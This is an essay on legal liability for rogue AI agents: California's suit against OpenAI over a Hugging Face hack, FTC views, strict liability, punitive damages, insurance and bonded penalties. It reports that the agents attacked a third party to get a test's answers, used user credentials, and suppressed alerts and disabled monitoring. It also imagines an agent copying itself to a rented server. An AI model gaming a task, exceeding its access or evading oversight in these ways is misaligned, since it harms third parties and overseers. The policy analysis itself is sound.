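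California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Those profits may be hard to calculate, because the model that led the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

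Both suits are at an early stage. The largest setback OpenAI has acknowledged so far is the pause and delay in training, which it imposed on itself.

### Reforms before any judgment

OpenAI announced its main changes before either lawsuit:

| Announced | Change | How it could reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Stricter controls on research systems | Prevention |
| 28 July | Deactivating and encrypting the prototype that led the attack | Incapacitation |
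| 26 August | Monitoring the reasoning of strong models in all training and tests that use tools | Prevention |
| 26 August | More training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible | A change in what the model tends to do |

Fear of a court judgment might have led to these reforms, although no actual judgment can have caused them. Companies consult lawyers long before anyone sues them, and California began investigating after the attack. Publicity is another plausible cause, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to act, since the agents had broken into its own systems, and it says that some of the changes were a response to the abilities of its next model, Astra. All of these pressures arose within a few weeks, so we can't tell from the timing which of them led to the reforms.

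If the California case brings out internal memos that compare the cost of monitoring with the cost of a lawsuit, that would be evidence that liability influences developers' decisions. A comparison with developers that faced the same publicity but less legal risk would also help separate the effect of liability from that of publicity.

It's also unclear how much the reforms reduced harm. In tests after the incident, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is promising, but the tests were simulated. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

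California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such a count could eventually show whether harm is falling, if it were adjusted for how many agents were running and how hard companies looked for incidents, because better monitoring will at first uncover more of them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

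The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, holds that companies are already responsible for what their agents do. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that existing laws should be tried before Congress writes new ones. He compared an agent to a tool, and said nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone told it to. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

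Ferguson's comparison fits a brokerage that tells its agent to mislead customers, but it fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI told its agents to solve a test and they attacked a third party. His objection to companies describing agents as if they were people to shift the blame is more convincing, since OpenAI chose the test, the model and the safeguards.

The FTC could reduce harm before it wins any case. Ferguson says that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need permanent records of who authorised each task and what limits applied. These records also make tracing and proof easier in private lawsuits.

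The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed laws to fill this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

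### Weil's case for wider liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for more of the harm their systems do. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, applies the argument to agents. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main faults in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

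Weil's remedy for the first is strict liability, which makes a company liable even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI with blasting and keeping a tiger, which the law already treats this way. Porcaro also wants courts to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous".

Strict liability might change little in the Hugging Face case, where there is already a good deal of evidence of carelessness. It matters more when a developer took every customary precaution but those precautions were too weak. Under a negligence rule, a developer may also avoid testing for dangers because the tests would create evidence that it knew about them, and strict liability removes that incentive.

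Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to address catastrophes. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he points out that if an AI system killed a million people, no company or insurer could pay the damages. Theprospect of being sued is therefore too weak a deterrent, for the reason Shavell gave about judgment-proof injurers. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil proposes charging for the risk in "near-miss" cases, where a system did limited harm but could easily have done far more.

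For example, suppose that 999 out of 1,000 failures of some kind cause $10 million in damage each, and the other causes $1 trillion. The developer can pay at most $100 billion, so no court could recover the remaining $900 billion. Spreading that sum over the 999 smaller cases adds about $901 million to each. A developer that expected to pay about $911 million for a $10 million accident would have reason to prevent the whole class of failures.

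The method's weak point is the estimate of one in 1,000. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the added damages should be about $90 million, and a court would have very little evidence for choosing between the two. The method also depends on near misses happening first. If the first failure is the catastrophe, the developer will have paid nothing beforehand, although it might still have been more careful if it foresaw the rule.

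OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", the kind of case Weil has in mind. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, but the same methods might have given them access to something far more sensitive.

Wider liability would still have to apply to the right company. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. One gap concerns products liability, the law on defective goods. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment and open-source release among the limits on what this law covers. OpenAI's prototype was a purely internal model, so a law that covered only products on sale might not cover the system that did the damage.

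### Objections to wider liability

Liability can deter useful work as well as harmful work. Suppose a new agent would earn its developer $20 million, bring its users another $200 million in benefits they don't pay for, and cause $50 million in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Releasing it would leave society $170 million better off. The developer would lose $30 million under strict liability, so it wouldn't release the agent. It would release the agent under a negligence rule, because it wouldn't be liable for harm it couldn't reasonably prevent, and the victims would bear the $50 million.

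Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could end the software industry's dynamism, and questions whether courts can define proper care for AI. That question matters more for negligence than for strict liability, which doesn't require a standard of care. Ferguson raised a similar concern about innovation in 2024, when he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought that penalising a developer for what other people might do with its product would discourage innovation. The Rytr case differs from holding a company responsible for an attack its own agents carried out.

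Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would hurt smaller developers most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that blocking state rules would leave nothing in place of the accountability that was starting to emerge. But Frazier's concern about size is serious, because a large developer can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt an equally careful small one.

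Insurance spreads that risk but can weaken the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer's expected liability is $50 million a year without monitoring and $10 million with it, and monitoring costs $20 million. An insurer that charges $50 million either way gives the developer no financial reason to monitor. An insurer that inspects the monitoring and cuts the premium to $10 million saves the developer $20 million after the cost of monitoring. That insurer acts partly as a regulator, but it needs to know which precautions prevent losses, and there have been few attacks by agents to learn from.

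*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Compulsory insurance provides money for victims even when it is badly priced and does little for safety.

### Compensation and fines

A developer that expects to pay $10 million has the same reason to be careful whether the money goes to the victim or to the state. But if the prospect of paying doesn't prevent the harm, only compensation helps the victim.

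The choice also affects how often violators pay. Victims who can expect compensation have a reason to report the harm, preserve evidence and sue. But someone who has lost $50,000 won't spend $200,000 on lawyers to recover it. A regulator can bring one case for thousands of such victims, although they may receive none of the fine.

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with two alternatives. One is a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. If every developer pays the same amount into it, developers save no money by being safer, so the scheme helps victims but doesn't deter harm. The other gives developers immunity from lawsuits if they adopt safeguards. This rewards prevention directly, but victims bear the loss if the safeguards fail.

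Unlike all of these, a court order to change a dangerous practice, which California is seeking, can reduce harm without altering anyone's payoff. It will do so only if the judge chooses a change that works and somebody checks that the company has made it. Delangue has asked for computing power for Hugging Face's users. Providing it would be a transfer, but it could also prevent later attacks if they used it to build better defences.

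### Bonds for agents with no reachable owner

Lopez (2026) observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California could sue because everyone knew whom the agents belonged to. Lopez imagines an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own money, which would make it hard to penalise anyone. Nobody has documented such an agent yet, but the same difficulty already arises when an owner is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad.

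Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) outlines the legal scholar Eric Alston's proposal to require bonds for AI agents. An agent would need a credential to use a venue, such as an exchange, and every credential would require a bond. The venue would hold the money and have first claim on it. If a defined event occurred, the agent would automatically forfeit the bond, and the venue could use the credential to exclude the agent. Alston wants the penalty to fall on resources the agent controls so that it immediately affects the agent's calculations. However, an operator would usually have to supply the money.

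That assumes the agent weighs consequences, which experiments with language models only partly support. Even if it doesn't, exclusion would still stop it from using the venue under that credential.

Alston also considers harm that no single agent causes. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each sell a little as a price falls, and together they cause a crash that costs a pension fund $5 million. None of them has done anything wrong individually. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, makes the general point that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. A venue could take $5,000 from the bond of every agent that sold during the crash. This would give agents a reason to sell more slowly, but it would also charge those that had ordinary reasons to sell.

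The outline doesn't specify who receives a forfeited bond. Paying it to the pension fund would compensate the fund. Destroying it, as Ethereum does, would help nobody directly. If the venue kept it, the venue would profit from every forfeiture, including mistaken ones.

Wrongly forfeited bonds could easily become the main cost of the system. Suppose an honest agent posts a bond of $1,000 and makes 10,000 trades a year, and the trigger misfires once in every 10,000 trades. The agent loses an average of $1,000 a year to misfires, compared with $50 in lost interest on the bond at 5%. An appeals process that returned nine out of ten wrongly forfeited bonds would reduce the average loss to $100 a year, but it would need someone to hear the appeals.

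Rivals might also set off a trigger on purpose. Alston warns that an optimising agent will try to get around any penalty rule, so he examines which triggers resist manipulation and where humans still need to decide, rather than proposing an ideal bond. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents shared 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. An automatic rule could have wrongly punished those users by forfeiting the bonds attached to their credentials.

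Operators can also avoid bonded venues altogether. Suppose 100 deceptive agents each cost customers 150 a day on one exchange. The exchange introduces a bond, which makes 40 of them stop and the other 60 move to an exchange without one:

| | Harm on the bonded exchange | Harm elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bond | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| After, if the 60 find as many victims | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
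| After, if the 60 find a fifth as many | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The bond does the most good if customers stay where bonds are required, because agents that leave then have few people to deceive. Alston would make bonds compulsory for every credential, but one country's law can't compel an exchange in another country to require them. A bond also wouldn't apply to an agent that breaks into a computer without asking for a credential.
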